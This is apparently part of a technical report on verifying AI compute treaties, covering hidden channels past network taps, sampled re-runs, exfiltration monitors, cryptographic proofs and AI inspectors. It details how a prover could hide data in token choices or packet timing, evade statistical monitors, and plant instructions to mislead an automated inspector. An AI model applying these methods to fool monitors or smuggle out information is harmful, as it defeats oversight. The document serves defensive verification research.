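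If an audit between rival states has to begin with the chips already installed at the example site, taps are the more realistic choice. Signed logs from those chips would still be worth collecting, because a prover who falsified them would also have to make them match the taps. A domestic regulator that trusts the chip makers might reasonably start with the logs.

### Communication that bypasses the record

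A prover could try to send information past the taps, for example through radio signals or the power lines, or hide it inside traffic that the taps record. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block even single-bit leaks is probably futile, because very slow channels favour the attacker. The practical aim is to make hidden communication too slow to be useful. For physical leaks, Cankaya thinks keeping the rate below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than reducing it to zero. The verifier could weaken the signals with filters and enclosures or drown them out with noise.

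A limit of one kilobit a second would protect large files well, since a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. Cankaya and colleagues argue more generally that almost any meaningful output is far too large for very slow channels, but this is less convincing for text. One kilobit is 125 bytes, or roughly 20 English words. At one kilobit a second, well over a million words could leak each day, enough for a modified copy of M to answer questions from the prover's staff. For a rule as strict as the example site's, the verifier would need a much lower limit or separate evidence that the supposedly idle accelerators were idle.

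The fastest remaining channel through the gateway is the model's own answers. Models choose many tokens partly at random, so the prover could select words that carry a hidden message. Re-running the job with the recorded random seed exposes most of this, but small differences in arithmetic leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Scaled down to the example site, the rate falls to 2 megabits a second, and sending the same model would take about 46 days. These worst-case figures assume that every accelerator is fully busy and the prover controls every answer. Exact re-running could shrink the channel further.

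Timing is easier to control. If the gateway released packets in batches every 10 milliseconds, a prover could send up to about 19 bits per batch over a 100-gigabit link by varying the number of packets. It could send far more by varying the order of packets from different connections. Fixing both the number and the order would remove most of this capacity.

The prover could also cut off answers at chosen points and blame broken hardware. At a normal rate of hardware failure, this would convey about one kilobit a day from 200,000 accelerators, or around 60 bits (about one word) at the example site. An unusual number of failures would stand out in the hashed record.

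The gateway does not limit hidden communication into the site, because customers' questions and files can contain almost anything. Researchers have not yet shown that a verifier can explain all outgoing traffic from the inputs, or that manufacturers can produce adequate power-line filters in large numbers. Cankaya wants a red team of friendly attackers to try to run undeclared jobs on monitored machines and get the results out, but that test has to wait for a working prototype.

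## Re-running a sample to check the record

A hashed record may have been false from the start, so the verifier repeats some of the recorded work to find out. At the example site, a check has four steps:

1. The verifier chooses one of the month's hashes at random.
2. The prover sends the traffic behind that hash, and the manifest entries that explain it, to a secured facility.
3. The facility hashes the traffic again to confirm that the prover sent the right data.
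4. The facility runs M on the recorded question with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also runs the filter on both.

A record fails if the prover cannot supply the data, or if the results differ by more than the parties agreed to tolerate.

### How many checks are enough

Let p be the share of records that are false. One random choice misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

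P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it draws. If a check catches a false record only with probability q, each check succeeds with probability pq, and

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

| Share of false records | 300 perfect checks | 300 checks with q = 0.5 | Perfect checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95% | 78% | About 300 |
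| 0.1 per cent | 26% | 14% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 0.015% | About 3 million |

Neither formula includes the total number of records. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a huge site therefore needs no more checks than a small one.

Suppose the prover ran modified copies of M on 100 accelerators all month and logged their answers as M's. About 1 per cent of the site's records would be false, and 300 perfect checks would very probably find one. A single copy on eight accelerators would make only 0.08 per cent of the records false. The same 300 checks would have a 21 per cent chance of catching it, which would deter the prover only if the penalty were at least about five times the gain. The verifier would need about 3,700 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

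These checks take little computing. Cankaya assumes records of 6,000 tokens, the average in a large study of real usage, and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. One accelerator like those at the example site, working at 40 per cent of its peak rate, would take 15 minutes to run 300 checks and about three hours to run 3,700.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. At the token rates assumed earlier, the site would produce about 100 billion answers of 500 tokens each in a month, so a one-in-a-million rate means 100,000 false answers. Checking 3 million answers would take only about 2,500 chip-hours, but if 300 of the month's answers were false, there would be a 99 per cent chance of missing them all. Sampling can limit large-scale cheating with little computation, but it cannot rule out rare, dangerous use.

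The value of q depends on the rule as well as the method. Suppose the prover switched the filter off for the whole month. When the facility re-runs the filter, it can detect this only in exchanges that the filter would have blocked. If that is one exchange in 1,000, q is 0.001, and 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of revealing that the filter was off, even though every record is false. A filter usually takes much less computing than the model, so the verifier could run it on many more records.

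The formulas also depend on how the verifier chooses what to re-run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the adversary can neither predict the next choice nor change its probability. The verifier must therefore choose after the prover has committed to the records.

Records must also be similar in size. If every record has the same chance of being chosen, a prover can pack forbidden work into a few very large ones. The verifier can prevent this by choosing records in proportion to the tokens or chip-hours they cover, though this makes a short dangerous exchange less likely to be chosen.

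An honest record can fail a check because re-running the same computation often gives a slightly different result. These false alarms accumulate over many checks, just as detections do. If each check wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest records, an audit of 300 records from an honest prover has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store most numbers in AI models with only a few digits and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

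An accelerator splits each long sum into parts that it computes at the same time. The split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests being processed together, known as the batch size. The batch size changes constantly on a busy service.

The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is selected, and therefore the text that follows. *DiFR* cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its most likely token.

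The verifier feeds the recorded question and answer through the model together, rather than generating a new answer, and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position. Each prediction is based on the recorded text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later positions. This also takes less time, because hardware typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

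A recorded seed removes most of the randomness from the choice of tokens. In a common method, the model gives each possible token i a score lᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = lᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The seed fixes every gᵢ, so an honest re-run can differ from the original only because of small errors in lᵢ. The seed should come from someone other than the prover; otherwise the prover could try many seeds until one produced the answer it wanted.

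### Tolerating small differences

*DiFR* scores each recorded token t by how far it falls short of v, the token the verifier would have picked. The score is zᵥ − zₜ, capped at a fixed maximum. It is zero when the tokens match, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each setup. Their honest runs used two types of GPU and different ways of splitting the model across chips. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case, counting only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches.

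| Departure from the declared setup | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate values compressed to 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

*DiFR*'s headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, calculated without a limit on false alarms. With this scoring, the method could not detect the temperature change unless the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover.

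In these tests, every token in a suspect batch came from the wrong setup. If a prover falsified 1 per cent of its answers, averaging over thousands of tokens from different answers would dilute the evidence with tokens from honest ones. The verifier would have to judge each answer separately, and 500 tokens may be too few to expose a subtle change. The researchers also did not test lightly fine-tuned copies, so q is unknown for the violation that matters most at the example site.

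*DiFR* also describes a more sensitive check. The prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations as it runs, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint from its own run. This check detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens. But a match shows only that M could have processed the text, not that M generated it. A prover could generate the answer with a modified copy of M, then run M over that answer and save M's fingerprint. The extra pass through M should deter someone cheating to save money, but not a state hiding a forbidden model.

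Rinberg and colleagues use seeds to catch a hacked server that hides a model's weights in its answers. For each recorded token, they estimate the probability that ordinary numerical noise would produce it under the recorded seed, and they check whether it was among the model's most likely tokens. If k tokens would be acceptable at some position, the server can hide at most log₂(k) bits there, and the sum of these limits over an answer caps the total leak.

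The tests used 500 prompts on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as below 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the introduction, a difference that matters across 100 billion answers.

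It also does not settle how to combine many weak signals. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show why a verifier cannot raise an alarm at every mismatch. In honest runs of four models, only 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed from the re-run, but 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one such token.

Their monitor keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. Let A be 1 if an answer contains a mismatch too large for a near-tie to explain easily, and 0 otherwise. Let r be an upper estimate of how often this happens in honest answers. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the evidence by

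1 + λ(A − r),

where λ sets how strongly it reacts. For an honest prover, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence rarely grows. The monitor averages seven such measures, each with a different definition of "too large", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs.

The guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate r. A prover controls its own software and can influence the prompts, so the verifier would have to re-estimate r after any significant change.

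The monitor detected every simulated attacker that did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker that knows the seed can change tokens only where two are nearly tied. The monitor detected this attacker on Qwen3-32B when the attacker hid about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to detect an attacker hiding 0.030 bits per token in any of 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers. A prover that runs its own machines would know the seeds, so the second attacker is the relevant one. At the example site, 0.030 bits per token is about 0.6 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in five months.

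### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya tries to remove the tolerance. He ran standard inference software on NVIDIA GPUs and found that most of the apparent randomness disappeared once he fixed the conditions that determine the order of additions. Two cards of the same type gave bit-for-bit identical results. The number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their content did not.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their software let parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever order they finished, and nobody can reproduce that order later. An agreement could ban such software, which Cankaya describes as rare in modern inference.

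The verifier doesn't need the prover's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's exactly. For a comparison, the prover would need to store only a hash of one set of such values from late in the computation.

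The sample is small enough to check on ordinary processors, even though they are slow. Checking 3,200 records a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three high-end processors, based on a simple count of operations. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many.

Checking for an exact match might also reveal hidden work. If the prover added undeclared requests to a declared batch, the larger batch would usually change the rounding of the declared answers. But some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results while the model processed the prompt. A modified copy of M that ran between the declared batches would not change their rounding.

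Exact replay has no statistical error rate, because a record either matches or does not. A mismatch could still come from a gap in the log or a hardware fault. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about thirty random memory errors per billion device-hours, which is rare enough that the verifier can deal with faults by repeating the check.

Cankaya has not yet tested the imitation program on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. The mixture-of-experts models he ran on GPUs gave identical results when re-run, except for one with integer weights. He did not test training or chips from other makers.

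The methods require different logs, in addition to the prompt and the answer:

| Method | What the prover must log | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, from tokens | Seed, sampling settings, model version and numerical precision | Average score over many tokens |
| *DiFR*, from fingerprints | Compressed internal values, typically from under 1 to 30 bytes per token | Distance between fingerprints |
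| Rinberg and colleagues | Seed, model release and code version for every answer, in a log that nobody can alter | Whether noise could explain each token |
| Cankaya | Type of chip, exact weights, division of the model among chips, software versions and batch size at each step, plus the seed and sampling settings if the tokens were chosen at random | Exact match of internal values |

Even the longest of these lists may be incomplete. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the exact template around the prompt, the contents of caches left by earlier requests, and the order in which requests arrived. According to the paper, a complete log makes it possible to trace differences but cannot guarantee an exact repeat.

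A prover could instead switch to software that always adds in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built this way, where an answer can be checked by comparing two strings of bytes. Cankaya cites an early version of such software that reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. However, if results don't depend on batch size, they can't help reveal extra requests.

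### Checking a training run

To check training, the verifier uses a transcript containing the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). It picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. The idea comes from an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later showed a cheater could forge logs that passed the check for less than the cost of honest training.

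*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the idea to rules on large-scale training. In this design, the chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold, and the prover must supply a transcript that leads to each snapshot the verifier inspects. The snapshots tie the transcript to what the chips trained, so a perfect transcript of some other model would not help the prover.

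*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) presents ways to test whether a training transcript is genuine, including defences against every attack on Proof-of-Learning published by then. One test checks whether the model at a given checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. The prover only has to fix the order of the data and the starting seeds, and keep the seeds. Scher and Thiergart describe the stronger goal of showing that no other transcript could have led to the saved weights.

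Re-running a sample takes more computation for training than for inference, because each segment between checkpoints can be a large job. For example, a model might have 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, and 0.1 per cent of the record of its training might be false.

| Segments in the run | Storage for checkpoints | Cost of re-running 300 segments | Chance of finding the false part |
|---|---|---|---|
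| 1,000 | 200 terabytes | 30 per cent of the run | 30 per cent |
| 100,000 | 20 petabytes | 0.3 per cent of the run | 26 per cent |

With more checkpoints, the checks take much less computation for almost the same chance of detection, but the prover must store 100 times as much data and pause more often to save it. These figures count only the weights, and a checkpoint normally also holds other data needed to resume training.

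Rounding differences are also harder to handle in training, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Some training software adds the results of parallel computations in whatever order they finish, although Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer repeatable alternatives. *Verde* (2025) provides a library of operations that give the same result on every run. It is designed for a scheme in which several trainers, at least one of them honest, do the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. If there is only one prover and it is distrusted, someone else would have to repeat the entire run.

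*SciCheck*, one of the newest designs, still re-runs selected segments. It was built for scientific research and adds a separate model that examines the whole submitted run.

### Cryptographic proofs instead of re-running

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check an answer without receiving the weights. The prover publishes a commitment to M's weights. For each selected record, it computes a proof that those weights, applied to the recorded question, give the recorded answer. The verifier checks the proof with far less computation than a re-run, and learns nothing else about the weights.

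Producing the proof is the slow part. According to *DiFR*, the system zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and another 986 seconds to generate the commitment. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives a similar proving time of roughly 15 minutes for a 2,048-token input. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take about 67 GPU-hours. A single proof over the finished text should be enough for each answer, just as a single pass is enough for a re-run. *DiFR* also repeats a much higher estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which counts a separate pass for every token.

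Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 7.7 GPU-hours, even though each covers twice as many tokens and the model is more than twice as large. But proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, so a busy site could prove only a sample of its answers, and the same sampling formulas would apply.

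The proofs in *Sable* are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The method therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Proof systems also work with integers, so the prover must replace the model with an integer version and serve that to users. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the switch lowered scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points.

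FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a version of Llama 4 that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, it proves about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024 tokens, so 300 windows would take about 46 minutes. By default, though, each proof confirms only one token, and the system does not check random sampling. Its commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of this size.

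The amount of computation needed for a proof still varies greatly between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took about 104 seconds on an ordinary processor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs for language models as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace high-volume serving.

Proving only part of each computation also saves time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every intermediate value and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, though its result for the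 largest model comes from a single run. Either check may miss a false computation if the error lies outside the sampled part, so q falls below 1 and the verifier needs more checks.

For training, *Verde* presents its referee scheme as a compromise between the expense of full verification and the insecurity of cheaper, approximate checks.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs of inference cover only the model's own computation, not the rest of the service, such as the tools it calls. At the example site, such a proof could show that M produced an answer, but the prover would need a separate proof that the approved filter had checked it.

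## Judging compliance without exposing secrets

A re-run can show that a declared computation happened, but not that the rule allowed it. If M helped someone design a weapon and the prover recorded the exchange honestly, the record would pass every re-run. A prover can also hide forbidden work behind a false record of harmless work. The verifier re-runs the recorded computation before judging the record's content, because a false record is not evidence of what the prover ran.

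Both tests require the customers' questions, M's answers and the weights. These are secret, so the parties need a way to examine them while showing the verifier only a verdict.

### Exact tests and judgements

Cankaya points out that software can check without ambiguity whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list, or whether an answer is evidence of a forbidden use, takes judgement.

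| Rule | How the verifier tests it | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models may run | Compare the hash of the weights used in the re-run with the list | Exact |
| The approved filter must be on | Run the filter on the recorded exchange and compare its decision with what the user received | Exact |
| No training on certain data | Search the training data for listed files, then read the rest for similar material | Exact for listed files, otherwise judgement |
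| A model's written reasoning must stay readable | Read samples and ask whether the reasoning explains the answer | Judgement |
| No help with weapons for people without clearance | Read the exchange and consider who made the request | Judgement |

Both clauses of the rule at the example site can be tested exactly because the parties settled the hard question when they approved the filter. If the filter misses a dangerous request, the exchange still passes. The prover knows the filter and can look for such requests.

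Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to re-examine old records with newer software. This would make cheating harder to hide, because the prover would have to anticipate what future software might detect. It deters the prover only if the penalty would still matter when the records are re-examined.

The safety tests used to approve a new model can expose secrets too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) describes a prototype that runs such tests on confidential-computing hardware, for cases where the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

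### Inside the auditing environment

Cankaya proposes an auditing environment inside the prover's data centre, perhaps as small as three server racks, with no network connection except a few controlled links. It contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An audit then takes place as follows:

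1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has selected over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no light source. The prover monitors the fibre for any signal travelling backwards.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a re-run. Optical splitters give every cluster the same inputs.
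3. Each cluster reassembles the data, checks it against the hashes and re-runs the work.
4. Each cluster applies the rule and reaches a verdict.
5. The clusters compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
6. A device that the prover controls forwards the result. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and changes the timing, which removes anything hidden in the original signal. The verifier's cluster receives a copy of what the device sent, so it can detect any alteration.

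If the record passes, the result might contain only the selected hashes. If it fails, the result might also point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Re-running a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for either party to inspect fully. Each party therefore pairs an untrusted accelerator with a simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer gives the accelerator the recorded inputs but withholds the recorded result, so that a compromised accelerator can't copy it. The simple computer then compares the accelerator's output with that result.

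Requiring the two clusters to agree gives each party a veto. The prover's cluster could block a damaging verdict by disagreeing with it, but the verifier would see that no result had arrived. The verifier's cluster could also disagree on purpose, and each deliberate fault would leak one bit about the data. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

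The auditing environment needs stricter protection than the rest of the site. A slow leak is acceptable at the taps around the accelerators, but in the auditing environment the verifier's own computer handles the prover's secrets, so leaking even a few bits could matter. The environment is easier to guard because it is small, but Cankaya has not settled how to install the clusters or supply them with power securely. Putting an environment at every site creates more places where secrets could leak, while sharing one requires the prover to send its data elsewhere.

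### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues would send the data to a neutral data centre, under the control of a third country or an international institution. Both parties would inspect the building and its hardware and monitor them continuously. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. They would also review the code before it runs, and confidential computing is meant to hide each party's data from the other.

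| | Auditing environment at the prover's site | Neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records go | They stay in the building | They travel, encrypted, to another site |
| What the prover must trust | The barriers around the verifier's computer | The host, the guards and the confidential-computing hardware |
| What the verifier must trust | Its own computer, and the guards who protect it on the prover's territory | The host, the guards and the same hardware |
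| Secret tests | Hard to hide, because both parties approve the code | Confidential computing can hide the verifier's test data |
| If the agreement collapses | The prover can seize the verifier's equipment | The host can seize the site, unless a party wipes its memory first |

The verifier may have good reason to keep its tests secret, because a prover that knew them could train a model to pass. But using confidential computing to protect them again makes the parties rely on a chip maker's hardware and keys. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable. Continuous guarding would make physical attacks harder, but it would not remove a flaw the manufacturer had built in.

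The parties could combine the designs by putting separately trusted computers in a neutral building. They would then depend less on any one chip maker, but the prover would still have to send its data there. Harack and colleagues also suggest using several neutral sites in different countries, so that no single host could block or manipulate every audit. They know of no public, robust solution to the security problems of even one such site.

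### Nuclear information barriers

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Radiation measurements can help confirm that an object is a warhead, but they can also reveal its design. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result.

Two examples cited by Cankaya, CIVET and TRIS, show that engineers can build a system that handles a secret measurement and gives a very short answer. CIVET analyses detector data on simple hardware, using software that the parties develop together, and gives inspectors a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation, the analysis of a compressed radiation spectrum.

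Information barriers have a weaker political record. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on them from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, but never put its inspection system into routine use.

The analogy fails when the verifier needs a complex computation. A nuclear barrier runs a fixed check on one kind of measurement, and both parties can inspect a machine that does only that. An AI audit has to re-run large models, read files of many kinds and apply rules that may change. Cankaya therefore replaces the mutually trusted machine with separate computers that check each other, but keeps the short answer. Text can also contain instructions meant to mislead an AI inspector, a danger that a radiation spectrum does not pose.

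AI verification has one advantage over nuclear inspection, which is that the auditing environment can use a hash to confirm that the prover has supplied the data that crossed the tap. A nuclear inspector must establish separately that the object in front of the detector is a genuine warhead.

### Automated inspectors

For rules that need judgement, a language model could read the private records and return a limited verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) implements such an inspector for software. The inspector runs on confidential-computing hardware, where it can list, search and read the prover's files. The prover first commits to a hash of every file, so it cannot swap files during the audit.

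The verifier asks questions such as whether the code implements the system described in a research paper. The inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. With four possible answers, each reveals at most two bits. In a session of 40 questions, the verifier can therefore learn at most

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits.

At that rate, extracting a one-terabyte model would take 100 billion sessions. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in four sessions, so the prover must limit the total leaked across all sessions. Even one bit could be valuable if it revealed whether a rival had adopted a particular training technique.

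Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, asking about five properties and treating the code as private. As a control, the inspector examined the wrong code for a paper. Rowstron reports that the inspector correctly distinguished code that matched the description from code that did not. This result is encouraging, but the wrong program is probably easier to recognise than one a prover has altered to look right. Judging whether a conversation is a forbidden use is also a different task from checking code against a paper.

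A prover can plant instructions in its files for the inspector to ignore problems. Rowstron accepts that the inspector cannot avoid reading them and relies on a signed record of everything the inspector reads, which would include the planted instructions and could later serve as evidence in court. But the detailed report is encrypted with the prover's key, so the verifier cannot read it without the prover's help. A court might compel a company to decrypt it, but a state could refuse, so a treaty would have to count refusal as a failed audit.

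At the example site, re-running limits where a prover could plant such text, because M's answers must match the recorded computation. But the prover could still pose as a customer and put anything in the questions. The inspector should therefore treat every record as possibly hostile, and the parties could agree that trying to manipulate the inspector is itself a violation.

A small model can judge compliance while running entirely on the protected hardware. A more capable external model may judge better, but it exposes some of the data to the company that runs it. In Rowstron's prototype, the prover chooses the external model and supplies the access key, an arrangement that a distrustful verifier could not accept.

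Roy Rinberg's *Auditor in a Box* describes a working prototype in which both parties sign a plan that fixes the inspector's instructions, computation and permitted outputs. The prototype uses a model with public weights so that both parties can examine it. But public weights also let a prover practise against an identical copy until it finds text that reliably misleads the inspector.

A reader's comment on the post suggests using a secret model that only the verifier trusts. The commenter recognises that such a model could leak information through deliberate false alarms, for example by accusing the prover only when the prover uses a certain training technique. The proposed safeguard is to require a majority verdict from five models made by companies in different countries, so that at least three would have to collude to send a hidden message.

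Voting could also reduce accidental mistakes. If each model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of records and the errors were independent, a majority would wrongly flag about one record in 100,000. But models learn from similar data, and the same misleading text might cause errors in several of them.

Cankaya also cites an inspector by Hausenloy and Li that used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. Another precedent is Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how customers use its Claude models, which shows staff only high-level summaries. Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't use its findings for automatic enforcement. How well inspectors resist deliberate manipulation is still an open question.

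Even a good inspector would be unreliable when violations are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of forbidden answers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones, and that one answer in a million is forbidden. A sample of 3,700 answers from the example site would produce about four false alarms and have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of containing any forbidden answers. Checking all 100 billion answers from the month would catch about 90,000 forbidden ones but also produce about 100 million false alarms. The verifier could use such an inspector to select records for closer study, but not to establish guilt.

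### Non-AI and classified workloads

The prover at the example site also runs weather simulations. A weather model does not belong on a list of approved AI models, but the verifier still needs to know that the job was a simulation. The prover could commit to the program, its input data and saved intermediate states. The auditing environment would then re-run randomly chosen parts, much as it would for a training run.

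Re-running a program shows that it produced the recorded result. An automated inspector could then read the code and report whether any part of it runs a language model. The parties could avoid repeating this review for common simulation programs by approving them in advance and checking their hashes, though each new version would need another review. Scientific programs may add numbers in an unpredictable order, which can change the result slightly between runs, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerance. If some programs proved too difficult to check this way, the prover could move them to ordinary processors outside the boundary.

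Classified work is harder to verify because even the subject of a job may be secret. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. They think serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable within about five years, but they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

An auditing environment on the prover's own territory suits classified work best, because the records never leave the site. The verdict should still give as little detail as possible. A verdict of "failed" is safer than "failed the rule on weapons research", which could reveal a secret programme. Even then, the number and timing of the hashes might show when an agency was busy. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the owner moved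 them to a secret location.

Exempting classified work is simpler, but the verifier must then count that work as unexplained computation. Eight exempt accelerators would be enough to defeat the rule at the example site, so exemptions suit only agreements that ban much larger workloads.

### What happens after an alarm

Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation to later work, partly because they are political, but the alarms in his design call for different responses.

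| Alarm | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The prover cannot supply data that matches a hash | Lost or damaged storage | Record a failed check, since the prover had a duty to keep the data |
| A re-run gives a different result | An error in the log, a software bug or a hardware fault | Repeat the re-run and examine the declared settings |
| The computers in the auditing environment disagree | A fault in one of them | Release nothing and test each computer on an agreed example |
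| An inspector flags the content | A misreading or missing context | Ask other inspectors and let the prover respond |

If the fault persists, the verifier can request more records from the same machines and period. Suppose tests have shown that honest faults affect one record in 1,000. The chance of finding three or more mismatches in another 100 records is then about 0.015 per cent. If the prover had falsified a tenth of those records, the chance would be 99.8 per cent. Repeated mismatches are very unlikely to come from random faults, but a software bug that affects many records could still cause them. The prover should then have to identify the bug and show that it reproduces the mismatches.

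*Auditor in a Box* proposes an appeal process for disputes about content. The post argues that if an alarm is false, evidence exists that would show this, and the accused prover has a strong incentive to find it. The prover submits the evidence or proposes a further question, and the inspector considers it under instructions that both parties have signed. A dishonest prover might submit one excuse after another until the inspector accepts one, so a public log records every appeal and its result.

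The post's claim that this can resolve almost any dispute seems too optimistic. A prover may no longer have the evidence that would clear it, or may consider that evidence more secret than the original record. An inspector that the prover has fooled once may also accept a false explanation.

Disclosure should therefore widen in agreed stages. The verifier might first learn only that a check failed, then which rule it concerned, and then which hashes were involved. As a last resort, Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors examine the data in a sealed facility and report a single bit, compliant or not. People can weigh context that software misses, but they will remember what they saw. The assessors might therefore have to accept a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for several years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation. Microsoft and Huawei offer a milder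 precedent, having let governments examine source code in tightly controlled facilities.

Verifiers could still learn to ignore alarms if false ones are frequent. A prover could exploit this by causing harmless faults for months before cheating. If verifiers instead treated every fault as a violation, Cankaya expects that false alarms would quickly destroy the agreement.

Most alarms could be resolved without human attention, by repeating the check or consulting another inspector. Tests before the agreement takes effect can also establish how often honest equipment fails, so that a later increase would itself be suspicious. The verifier could occasionally insert a known violation to confirm that inspectors and staff still respond. *Auditor in a Box* argues that an easy appeals process allows a more sensitive inspector, because false alarms then take little effort to clear. This holds only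 if the appeals take little effort in total, and the 100 million appeals at the example site would take a lot.

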